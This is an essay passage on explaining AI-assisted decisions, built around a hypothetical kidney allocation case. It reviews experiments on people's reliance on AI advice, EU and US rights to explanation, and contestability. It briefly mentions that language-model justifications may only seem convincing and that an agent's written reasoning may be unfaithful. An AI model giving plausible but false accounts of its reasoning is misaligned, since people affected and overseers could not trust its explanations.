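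In the first study, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues, 2023), about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. Buijsman reports that the AI was 86% accurate, but that people who saw only its verdicts were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with its help, because they mostly kept their first answers.

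The AI was 86% accurate in general, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the 16 reviews so that it would be wrong about half of them, to see how people handled bad advice. Anyone who followed its advice every time would therefore have scored 50%, not 86%. The participants could hardly tell good advice from bad. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they kept it 72% of the time if it was right and 70% of the time if it was wrong.

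In the other experiment, described in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to pick out job applicants who were good at mathematics. The applications came from an international skills survey, so he knew each applicant's real score. Some recruiters had no AI, and others had a system that they knew was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time.

| Help | Recruiters' accuracy |
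| --- | --- |
| None | 72.3% |
| AI that was 75% accurate | about 75.4% |
| AI that was 85% accurate | about 74.4% |
| AI that was almost always right | about 84.8% |

Recruiters did slightly worse with the 85% system than with the 75% one, and Dell'Acqua concludes that good AI lets people "fall asleep". There was a clear difference in time, as those with the 75% system spent about ten seconds longer on each application, compared with a total of about 20 seconds for recruiters without AI. But the one-point gap in accuracy could easily be chance (p is about 0.5), although it becomes borderline significant when Dell'Acqua accounts for the recruiters' confidence. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the gap would replicate and points out that the two groups read differently worded descriptions of their systems.

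Collins thinks the more important comparison is between the recruiters and the software. If the recruiters had always followed the 85% system, they would have matched its accuracy. They were right only 74% of the time, so he would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. Even the recruiters with nearly perfect advice overruled it often enough to lose about 15 points of accuracy.

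If people spoil an accurate system's results, someone who cares only about outcomes could either add explanations or remove the people. Buijsman concedes that there is no outcome-based objection to an opaque system that still gives better results in practice. His argument therefore supports explanations mainly where there is some other reason to keep a person involved. There is one in the kidney case, because nobody can say that a ranking is "85% accurate" about whether long survival should count for more than a long wait.

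The other half of step 3, about correcting mistakes, is stronger. Sometimes the cause of an error is obvious from the output. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, people could guess why without looking inside the software. A small clinic's effect on a ranking is much harder to guess. Buijsman also notes that a patient may accept every fact in her record and still object to a conclusion drawn from them, and she can't argue with it if nobody tells her how it was reached.

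### Do explanations help, or do they just persuade?

Researchers have tested step 4 the most since language models began generating explanations for their answers. A good explanation should make people more likely to accept right advice and to reject wrong advice. If it only makes them more likely to accept right advice, it may just be making them agree more.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with visual puzzles and logic questions from the American law school entrance test. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most participants. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars. The experiments measured acceptance and rejection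 in different ways, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Task and type of explanation | Right advice accepted, without and with explanation | Wrong advice rejected, without and with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hotel reviews, influential words highlighted (Schemmer and colleagues) | 29.6%, 38.9% | 71.9%, 69.5% |
| Car prices, explanation in words (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.9%, 74.6% | 40.0%, 37.7% |
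| Science problems, argument for the answer (Palod and colleagues) | 60.4%, 74.0% | 45.8%, 42.0% |
| Science problems, the model's own reasoning (Palod and colleagues) | 60.4%, 75.0% | 45.8%, 46.0% |
| Science problems, arguments for and against (Palod and colleagues) | 60.4%, 67.7% | 45.8%, 53.1% |
| Logic questions, explanation by a language model (Cohen and colleagues) | 62.5%, 89.2% | 27.5%, 47.5% |

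Explanations made people accept more right advice every time. They seldom made people better at rejecting wrong advice, which is what the coordinator is there for. It would be too strong to say that explanations only persuade, because acceptance usually rose more for right advice than for wrong. Palod and colleagues do say that models' written reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but in their own figures it left the acceptance of wrong answers where it was. (There were only 25 people in each of their groups, so differences of a few points mean little.)

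In the visual puzzles, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the answer and was about 49% after the explanation. Only the explanation made them more confident.

The logic questions are the exception. People who saw a language model's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its answer and 60% for the model alone, though they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. The explanations probably helped here because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it. Someone who reads "this follows from the second sentence" can reread that sentence, while a participant who reads that certain words suggest a fake review has nothing to check the claim against.

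Other work supports this. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's ability to verify a claim predicted their reliance better than explanations did. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more said they relied on it more, while people who used the underlying evidence more said they relied on it less. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more inclined to look at the evidence.

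Buijsman acknowledges that the usual explanation methods have done little to improve how people rely on AI. He replies that these methods have not made people better at predicting what a system will do. They therefore probably have not improved understanding either, and the experiments cannot show what real understanding would achieve. He also cites two studies in which over-reliance fell when researchers designed explanations to make the AI easy to check. His reply seems fair, and the logic questions support it. But it means his argument favours explanations that people can check, which most systems do not provide.

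The explanation "ranked ninth because of low expected survival" would be nearly useless to the coordinator, since she has no independent estimate to compare it with. "Ranked ninth mainly because of her clinic's past results" would be very useful, because the coordinator could see immediately that those results might have nothing to do with the patient. The coordinator can also check a dialysis date. An argument for ranking the patient higher, shown next to the argument for ranking her ninth, might also help if the small gain in Palod and colleagues' experiment is real.

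### Decisions that a person can explain without the AI

Since nobody can yet explain many of the best systems properly, Buijsman does not want to ban opaque AI from important decisions. He proposes changing its job. An opaque system may support a decision as long as a person can fully explain the decision without referring to the system. This normally rules out systems whose output is more or less the decision itself, such as "reject this applicant" or "offer the kidney to this patient", with a human to check it. He gives three examples of arrangements that he thinks are acceptable:

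- A system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, does not say whether a patient has it. It suggests possibilities to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty. The doctor then makes a diagnosis from test results that she understands.
- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, instead of two radiologists. If either saw a possible cancer, the woman had further tests.
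- A health insurer lets AI approve straightforward claims. The rest go to employees, who assess them without AI, so a person can explain every rejection.

These designs are sensible, and they don't rely on a bored person to catch a machine's rare mistakes. In the sepsis example, the doctor can explain her diagnosis from the tests she ordered. But if the system never suggested the test that mattered, her explanation will sound complete and nobody will notice the omission. Buijsman's arrangement works only if she could still have thought of that test herself, and he says it assumes clinicians keep this skill.

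The insurer's method does not work for allocating kidneys. It works for insurance because paying one person's claim takes nothing from anyone else, so nobody needs an explanation of an approval. But when the network offers a kidney to one patient, it denies that kidney to everyone else who could have used it.

The screening method could be adapted. A doctor and the system could each choose from the leading candidates without seeing the other's choice, and a small panel could settle any disagreements. The patient from the small clinic would have had a much better chance. The panel would need to decide within hours and give its own reasons.

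Buijsman's standard also raises a problem for a more modest design, in which an opaque model predicts survival and a published formula weighs survival against waiting time. The coordinator could explain the formula, but she would also have to say that the other patient is likely to live nine years longer. If her only ground for this is the model, she has cited the AI. Taken strictly, the standard would forbid this unless doctors could support the estimate from the records. That may be too strict, because doctors routinely cite laboratory machines they can't explain. However, doctors can repeat a blood test on another machine, while the network may have no second way of predicting this patient's survival.

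### Is the coordinator's reason the real one?

Suppose the network continues to show the coordinator the AI's ranking and let her decide. She sees that the patient is ranked ninth, opens the patient's record, and notices that the patient is 61 and that one heart test was slightly abnormal. She offers the kidney to someone else and writes "age and cardiac risk". This explanation does not mention the AI, so on paper it meets Buijsman's standard. But she might not have thought the heart test important if the patient had been ranked first.

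She may be sincere, as the shoppers with the stockings were. But she knows from the ranking which conclusion needs reasons before she has looked for any.

A little evidence suggests that AI can affect people's moral choices about who should get a kidney. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, told people that an AI had assessed their values, but the assessment was random. Participants then chose between pairs of patients, one of whom would live longer while the other had more dependants. People given no assessment chose the longer-lived patient 45% of the time on average, compared with 56% for people told that they cared more about life expectancy. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), and people told that they cared more about dependants showed no clear change. In an earlier experiment, where participants made ten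 choices before they saw the assessment, the assessment had no detectable effect.

Chan and colleagues suggest that those earlier participants may already have settled on their own rules. If so, the network could protect the coordinator's judgement by having her choose before she sees the ranking. Schemmer and colleagues mention research in which this order reduced over-reliance. Choosing first would also leave a record of what she thought beforehand.

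The network could also test how much the ranking influences coordinators' decisions. Suppose coordinators agree with the system's first choice in 95% of cases when they can see it and in 60% when they can't. Then the ranking probably determined the decision in roughly a third of cases, whatever reasons the coordinators wrote down. The network could also add a few old cases with deliberately wrong rankings and count how many the coordinators catch. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto scans of harmless bags.

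The coordinator's explanation has some value even if the ranking prompted her reasons. She has taken responsibility for the claim that age and cardiac risk justify the decision, so the patient's own doctor can reply that the heart test was trivial, which would not be possible with an unexplained ranking. But there may have been no one who considered the patient's case before deciding against her.

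### When the system is better than the person checking it

Now suppose that the system really is better than the coordinator at part of the task, such as predicting survival. Let *a* be the share of its recommendations that are right, *w* the share of wrong ones that she corrects, and *r* the share of right ones that she mistakenly overturns. Then the share of final decisions that are right is

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w*.

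She improves on the system only if *w*/*r* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). (Schemmer and colleagues give a similar condition.) The better the system is, the more discriminating she has to be:

| Accuracy of the system | How many times likelier she must be to correct a wrong recommendation than to overturn a right one |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 85% | 5.7 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

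In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the people who answered logic questions with the help of explanations did better than any other group. They corrected 47.5% of the system's wrong answers and departed from 10.8% of its right ones. This improved on the system's own accuracy, which was 60%. With a system that was 85% accurate, the same behavior would have produced about 83% accuracy, slightly worse than the system alone. People might have trusted a better system more, but then they would probably have caught fewer of its errors. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone.

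So the coordinator has a hard choice when the system predicts better than she does. If she defers to it, her reason for accepting the prediction is that the system is usually right, which may be a good reason but is not one of her own. If she relies on her own judgement, she can explain the decision herself, but some patients will die sooner because her predictions are less accurate.

The coordinator should still disagree with the system when she knows a relevant fact that it lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who showed in the 1950s that simple formulas often predict better than experts, imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. The coordinator may know that a patient caught an infection yesterday, or that a record belongs to somebody else with the same name. Experts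 tend to see such exceptions too often, so the network could let her overrule a prediction only when she can name a fact that the system did not have. This would keep *r* low and give every override a reason that another doctor could check. It would not have caught the clinic problem, because the system already had the clinic's name.

This arithmetic does not apply to the weight that waiting time should have against survival, because *a* has no agreed value there. The coordinator still should not set that weight herself, because if each coordinator used her own, a patient's chances would depend on who was on shift. The reason for the weight has to come from the people who set the network's policy, and the coordinator can pass it on only if the system follows that policy.

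## What explanations does the law require?

If the hospital network were in the European Union, its legal obligations would depend partly on whether the coordinator really decides or just confirms the ranking. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people extra rights when a decision that significantly affects them is "based solely on automated processing". The network might hope to avoid these rules by having a coordinator sign every offer.

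In 2023, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied the scores and that lenders made the decisions. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), the test is whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

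The reasoning seems to apply to the network too, even though SCHUFA was a separate company and the network produces its own rankings. If coordinators agreed with the system's first choice far more often when they could see it, the network would struggle to show that they did not draw strongly on it.

### What the GDPR gives the patient

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows these decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Decisions that use medical records also need either the person's explicit consent or a basis in substantial public interest.

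Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets a person request "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the regulation mentions an explanation of a decision only in its preamble.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled the question. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her about the logic involved. Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her more than it already had. It lost in court in 2019 but still gave her no further information.

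It had told her that it gave equal weight to certain facts about her, and it had sent her a score that suggested very good credit. This was strange, because the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

A Vienna court that had to enforce the 2019 ruling asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert said CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the company should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

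The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach a particular result. The explanation has to let her understand which of her data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The company could not excuse itself by saying that its calculations were complex. The Court added that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

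The Court's main reason resembles Vredenburgh's argument about self-advocacy. CK has a right to give her view of the decision and contest it, and she cannot use that right properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

Under this ruling, the kidney patient could ask for more than the general account of the rules that Vredenburgh proposes, because the right covers the result as well as how the system works. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court had required companies to disclose only the general weight of each factor, not its effect on one person. The 2025 judgment makes that view harder to defend.

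The network would also have to tell the patient that the system had used her clinic, since that is part of her personal data. But it could bury the clinic in a list of two hundred items, or tell her truthfully that a different age would have changed the result without mentioning that a different clinic would have too. A national court would have to decide whether such a letter described the principles that the system applied.

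"Actually applied" may be the most important phrase in the judgment, because it rules out an explanation that is plausible but false. If the company's real assessment of CK differed from the one based on equal weights, it has to explain how it reached the real one. Similarly, a hospital that relied on a post hoc explanation method would need good evidence that the method described its system correctly.

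But the Court did not set a test for whether an explanation is true, and CK could hardly carry one out. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to check, warning that companies could otherwise send people incorrect information and make the right to an explanation useless. The Court's ruling contains no such requirement. CK can get a copy of her data and have errors corrected, but in practice a regulator or a court will usually have to check whether the explanation is true.

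### Who can see a trade secret?

Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if it would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that this was incompatible with the GDPR. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Secrecy can limit the explanation, but it doesn't justify refusing to provide any information.

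In the kidney case, the developer might want to keep its model secret, and a full account of why someone else came first would include that person's medical records. A regulator could examine the model and the records, then tell the patient whether the network's explanation was accurate. This is close to Lazar's suggestion that representatives could receive some explanations on the public's behalf.

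The procedure is also slow. CK won her case in 2019, and in 2025 the Court of Justice was still deciding what the company owed her. The Court interprets EU law but leaves the dispute itself to the national court, so it then sent the case back to Vienna. A patient on dialysis may not live long enough to benefit from such a procedure, although later patients at her clinic might benefit.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

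Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act contains another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, and these do not have to be fully automated. So it would apply even if the coordinator thought hard about each patient and often overruled the ranking. The patient could ask the network for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

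The right has several limits:

- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- The system must be on a list in Annex III of the Act, which includes many uses in hiring, lending and public services. A system that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a medical device is not on the list, so the kidney patient might have no claim under Article 86.
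- Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right.

Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 does not mention the system's logic. The network could argue that it had complied if it told the patient that the system ranked her ninth, that the coordinator followed the ranking, and that expected survival mattered most. She could reply that her clinic was one of the main elements of the decision, but the network would first have to know this.

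It is also doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act, including Article 86, has applied in general since 2 August 2026. But in Regulation 2026/1744, an amendment adopted that year, the European Union postponed the main rules for systems on the Annex III list to 2 December 2027. It said that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The amendment did not change the text of Article 86.

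However, the postponed rules include Article 6, which determines which AI systems are high-risk. When the postponement was still a proposal, a working paper from the Council of the European Union discussed the effect on Article 86, reasoning that no AI system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. If that is right, Article 86 is formally in force but has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

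The working paper does not bind any court, and a lawyer could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the Annex III list and so does not depend on Article 6. This argument seems weak, because Article 86 covers only *high-risk* systems on the list, and Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk.

Some people may have to wait much longer. Under the amended Act, high-risk systems already in use before the December 2027 date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. But a private hospital network that bought its system in 2026 and never significantly changed its design might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

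Officials can find out more than the patient can. Górski notes that the authorities supervising AI products can get access to source code. Under the 2026 amendment, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those dealing with discrimination, can obtain documents about a system, in accessible language, through these authorities. An equality body could use this power to investigate the patient's complaint even if she had no right to the documents herself.

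### Guidance on AI agents

International guidance describes a more detailed explanation than Article 86 does. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) coordinated the Singapore Consensus, in which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries set out priorities for AI safety research. A companion report proposes ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks in many steps.

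Legibility is the capacity to represent how an agent makes decisions, including its plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning, in terms that people can understand. Those people include outsiders affected by the agent's actions. The companion report distinguishes legibility from auditability. An agent is auditable if people can reconstruct what it did, though they might still not understand it. For example, a hospital could have a complete log of an agent's ten thousand operations and still be unable to use it to answer a patient's questions.

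According to the companion report, developers should build tools that explain each stage of a task, and deployers should choose which important decisions the agent will point out to users as it makes them. The report also describes a proposed "Minimal Explanation Packet", which would combine a summary of the agent's plan, a record of each tool's inputs and outputs, and signs of whether the agent had followed the organisation's policies. It accepts that an agent's written reasoning may not be faithful. The tool records might help, because an investigator could compare them with the agent's account.

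None of this gives the patient anything she could enforce. The Consensus describes itself as a scientific consensus on research priorities and "not a policy document". The companion report calls legibility one of the best-established requirements in the governance of advanced AI and cites Article 86 as an example. Article 86 is weak evidence that people can already demand explanations, although many governments and companies do endorse legibility.

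### Reasons for refusing credit

People who are refused a loan have stronger rights. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since November 2026. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) entitles the applicant to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. This right does not depend on how strongly a bank employee relied on the score.

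The directive also requires lenders to base their decisions on relevant and accurate information about the applicant's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. An applicant who learns that the lender looked at her friends on social media can therefore point to a rule that the lender seems to have broken. The kidney patient would find it harder to use an explanation that mentioned her clinic, unless a law or published policy specified which facts the network was allowed to consider.

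Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons when they turn someone down. The regulation that implements the Act requires the lender to state the specific, principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. However, the official commentary allows the lender to name a factor, such as "length of residence", without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. In Taylor's terms, the applicant learns what made the difference but not why.

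In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal agency, issued guidance on how this duty applies to complex models. The Bureau said that lenders cannot use a model that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. This came close to making intelligibility a condition for using AI in lending. The Bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025, but the Act and the regulation remain, so lenders must still give reasons whatever model they use.

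The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of automated decisions. Some states are making their own rules, and Colorado's SB 26-189 is due to take effect in January 2027.

American courts have also accepted secrecy in more serious matters than credit. Górski cites the 2016 Wisconsin case of Eric Loomis, who was sentenced by a court that used a risk score from COMPAS, a program whose maker kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the secrecy because the judge had a separate rationale for the sentence. In Europe, by contrast, the SCHUFA ruling means that heavy reliance on a score can turn the score itself into the decision that needs explaining. The Wisconsin approach works only if the judge's reasons really were separate. As with the coordinator who writes "age and cardiac risk", that is hard to know once the judge has seen the score.

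| Law | When it applies | What the person can learn | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Fully automated decisions, including scores on which others draw strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of a high-risk system on the Annex III list | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably no effect until December 2027 |
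| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effects on the decision | Applies since November 2026 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Refusals of credit, with or without AI | The specific, principal reasons | In force |

### Should the law ask for justification instead?

Górski thinks that rights like these can become a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with a duty to be transparent but the people affected learn nothing useful. The argument has three steps:

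1. The usual explanation methods come from the needs of developers, who want to find faults in their models and improve them.
2. Consumers need something different, namely knowledge that they can act on to protect their interests.
3. Neither the raw output of an explanation method nor a notice that the company used AI gives them this.

Some of the evidence comes from earlier research in which Górski took part. Researchers showed lawyers texts that an AI system had classified, marking the parts that had most influenced the classification. The lawyers, who were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, were unsure what to make of the markings. Tax lawyers similarly found that technical explanations looked nothing like the material they normally worked with. If people with legal training have this trouble, a borrower will probably not find a table of SHAP values much easier to understand.

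Górski proposes that the law should require a justification that sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and connects them to the decision with an argument the consumer and a supervisor could follow. Even if judges nearly always accept what an expert witness says, a judgment cannot merely report that the expert decided the case. A bank should likewise not be able to say only that a scoring agency gave the applicant a low score.

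This may not require new legislation. Górski argues that courts should read the existing right to an explanation broadly enough to include a justification. European guidelines on the GDPR already support this reading, because under them organisations should tell people why the categories of data used are pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. On this reading, the kidney network would have to tell the patient why her clinic's past results should count against her, or admit that it had no reason.

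The criticism of technical explanations seems right but incomplete. The Court of Justice agrees that handing someone a formula is not an explanation, but some technical explanations are useful to ordinary people once somebody puts them into words. One of Górski's own examples is a statement that a credit application would have succeeded if the applicant had been 50 or younger. Anyone can understand this statement, and it mentions age, which a well-argued justification might not have done. Górski points out that someone could use it in court as evidence of age discrimination.

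Like the justifications Babic and colleagues propose, a sound legal justification may leave out what decided the patient's rank. A letter that gave her only such a justification would fail under the GDPR, because it would not describe the principles the system actually applied. So the patient needs to know both what produced her rank and why the network thinks this was a good reason. A broad reading of the law could give her both.

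Górski also suggests that language models could write the justifications, using the details of the case and the output of the technical methods. Logical rules written by people who know how the system works would help support the result. This could make individual letters affordable for a lender with millions of customers. But Górski warns that language models can present false information as fact and that their justifications may only *seem* convincing, so somebody would still have to check each letter against what the system did.

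## What does a person need to understand in order to appeal?

Suppose the hospital network sends the patient a letter that fully meets European law. She still has to decide whether to appeal, which requires grounds beyond disappointment. She might think that the network got a fact wrong, misapplied its own rule, followed an unjust rule or discriminated against her. Each complaint depends on different knowledge.

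| Ground of appeal | Example | What someone must know | Who must know it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong facts | The record says the patient started dialysis a year later than she did | What the record contains, what is true, and whether the correction changes her rank | The patient can spot the mistake, but the network has to rerun the ranking |
| A rule misapplied | The policy is to rank by expected survival, and the system underestimates hers because of her clinic | The rule, her circumstances, and how the system got from one to the other | A doctor or adviser, and a reviewer with access to the system |
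| An unjust rule | The system counts each year of life in a wheelchair as 0.7 of a year | What the rule is, whom it affects and the reasons for it | Patients, the public, and a body with the power to change the rule |
| Unlawful discrimination | The patient would have ranked higher if she had been white | Whether a protected characteristic, or something that stands in for it, made a difference | An adviser, equality body or court that can compare many patients |

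An appeal panel usually has to apply the network's rules as they are. So a patient who thinks survival counts for too much will probably lose her appeal, however well she understands the ranking. She would do better to complain to the committee that sets the policy.

### Checking the facts, the sums and the rule

People can often check facts about themselves if someone shows them the record. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing his COMPAS score. The state's Supreme Court pointed out in 2016 that the score drew on his own answers and his public criminal record, so he could check that both were accurate. But he could not find out how the program weighed them, so he had no way to show that it had weighed them wrongly. The court said that judges should in future receive a written warning about the secrecy and other limits of such scores. A warning may make a judge more careful,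 but it does not give the defendant the information he needs to appeal.

The Houston school district used a secret program from the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test scores, and it treated low estimates as a reason for dismissal. The teachers' union sued. In 2017 a federal judge let its claim of unfair procedure go to trial because teachers could not recalculate their own scores. An unnoticed typing mistake or fault in the code could have led to a teacher's dismissal. The judge thought the remedy was to drop the policy, not to make SAS publish its program. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

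In both cases, secrecy kept people from checking how their scores were calculated. Loomis's judge had given other reasons for the sentence, but a Houston teacher could lose her job mainly because of her score.

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income. Anyone could understand this method, but it was unlawful. The law based benefits on what people had earned in each fortnight, and an average does not prove that, even if the yearly figures are correct and the computer applies the formula perfectly. The government conceded the point in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato.

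Many people who received a demand looked for old payslips to show that they owed nothing. This made sense if they assumed that the government had the law right and must have got a fact wrong. To find the real fault, they would have had to know both how the government had calculated the debt and what the law counted as proof of one. They could learn the calculation from an intelligible formula, but not the legal standard.

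Discrimination can be hard to find even with the right sort of explanation. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, consider a woman who was not offered a job interview. She would still have been turned down if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but a white man would have got the interview. She would have evidence of discrimination only if somebody tested both changes together. With three yes-or-no characteristics there are seven combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

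### Getting a better decision next time

Computer scientists have mostly worked on a different kind of help, called algorithmic recourse, which is advice about what to change to get a better decision in future. It usually takes the form of a counterfactual explanation, such as a lender telling an applicant that she would have got the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. If she finds a better job and applies again, she may well succeed. But the explanation could be true whether or not the lender was right to refuse her, so it isn't evidence of a mistake.

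Huang and Grote point out that recourse takes the decision for granted and treats the two sides as partners. Someone who contests a decision thinks it was wrong, and the organisation may prefer that she never finds out why. She also tends to need different facts from someone seeking recourse. Good advice is about things people can change, such as their savings or work experience, so methods for giving advice often leave out race and age. But to complain about a decision that depended on her race, she would need to know that it did.

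In one of Huang and Grote's examples, Kenji would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. A program that looks for the smallest change that would have got him the job might report only the missing year. Huang and Grote think Kenji should still be able to rely on the fact about race, since there is no neutral way to decide which change is smaller. They also worry about what the philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking", in which an organisation picks whichever true explanation suits it best.

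So advice can do harm if people mistake it for an answer to their complaint. Kenji might spend a year gaining experience to satisfy an employer that should have hired him already.

### Why a strange explanation does not prove a mistake

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that an odd explanation usually doesn't show that the system made a mistake. They judge decisions by the decision-maker's own standards. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know who will, so it lends when an applicant's chance of repayment, given the facts on file, is above some threshold. A refusal is wrong about the *person* if she would have repaid. It is wrong about the *evidence* if the facts on file put her chance above the threshold but the model put it below.

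They then ask whether popular explanation methods can reveal either sort of error, and use a small invented model to prove that a counterfactual explanation cannot. In this version of the example, each applicant's financial strength score equals her true chance of repaying. The lender wants to lend to everyone above 50%, but its faulty model approves only people between 25% and 75%.

| True chance of repaying | Right decision | The model's decision |
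| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 26% | Refuse | Lend |
| 74% | Lend | Lend |
| 80% | Lend | Refuse |

The explanation can show a refused applicant that two decisions cannot both be right, but it does not settle which one is wrong. Someone refused at 20% learns that she would have got the loan at 26%. She can rightly object that such a small difference should not matter, but the lender should have refused her at either figure, and the model's mistake is approving applicants at 26%. Someone refused at 80% learns that she would have got the loan at 74%, and here the refusal is the mistake.

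Freiesleben and colleagues found a real example in 1,000 German credit records. Their model refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks but would have accepted the same person if he had asked for 1,382. That looks absurd, yet it may mean only that the model would have been wrong to grant the larger loan. (They chose a model that fitted its training data too closely. It was right 68% of the time, and a lender that accepted everyone would have been right about 70% of the time, so a well-built model might produce fewer such oddities.)

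LIME, which estimates how much each fact raised or lowered the score, provides even weaker evidence. For the same applicant, it indicated that asking for more money helped him. If it should have hurt him instead, the model must be misjudging the chances of at least one similar applicant. But a model can get a probability wrong and still make the right decision. In the invented example, the model gives a person an 80% chance when her true chance is 60%, and correctly lends to her.

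Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar argument about Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts that are enough to produce the decision almost regardless of the others. For instance, a model might refuse nearly everyone who has a weak current account and wants a long loan, while an applicant believes good savings should be enough to get one. They say this conflict, too, shows only that there is a mistake somewhere among similar cases.

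This part is less convincing. If good savings are enough, and she has them, the refusal must be wrong. Their counterexample avoids this only because it concerns someone just outside the group the rule covers. But she would win her appeal by citing the rule and her savings, without needing an Anchors explanation, so they still seem right that the explanation method adds little.

Freiesleben and colleagues' argument is about what justifies *overturning* a decision. Huang and Grote distinguish this from triggering a review, which should require weaker evidence, and an odd counterfactual may well be enough for that. Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside complaints about discrimination and unjust rules. If an applicant learns that she would have got the loan if she had been white, she doesn't have to show that she would have repaid it, because the lender should not have used her race.

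### Evidence that the decision was wrong

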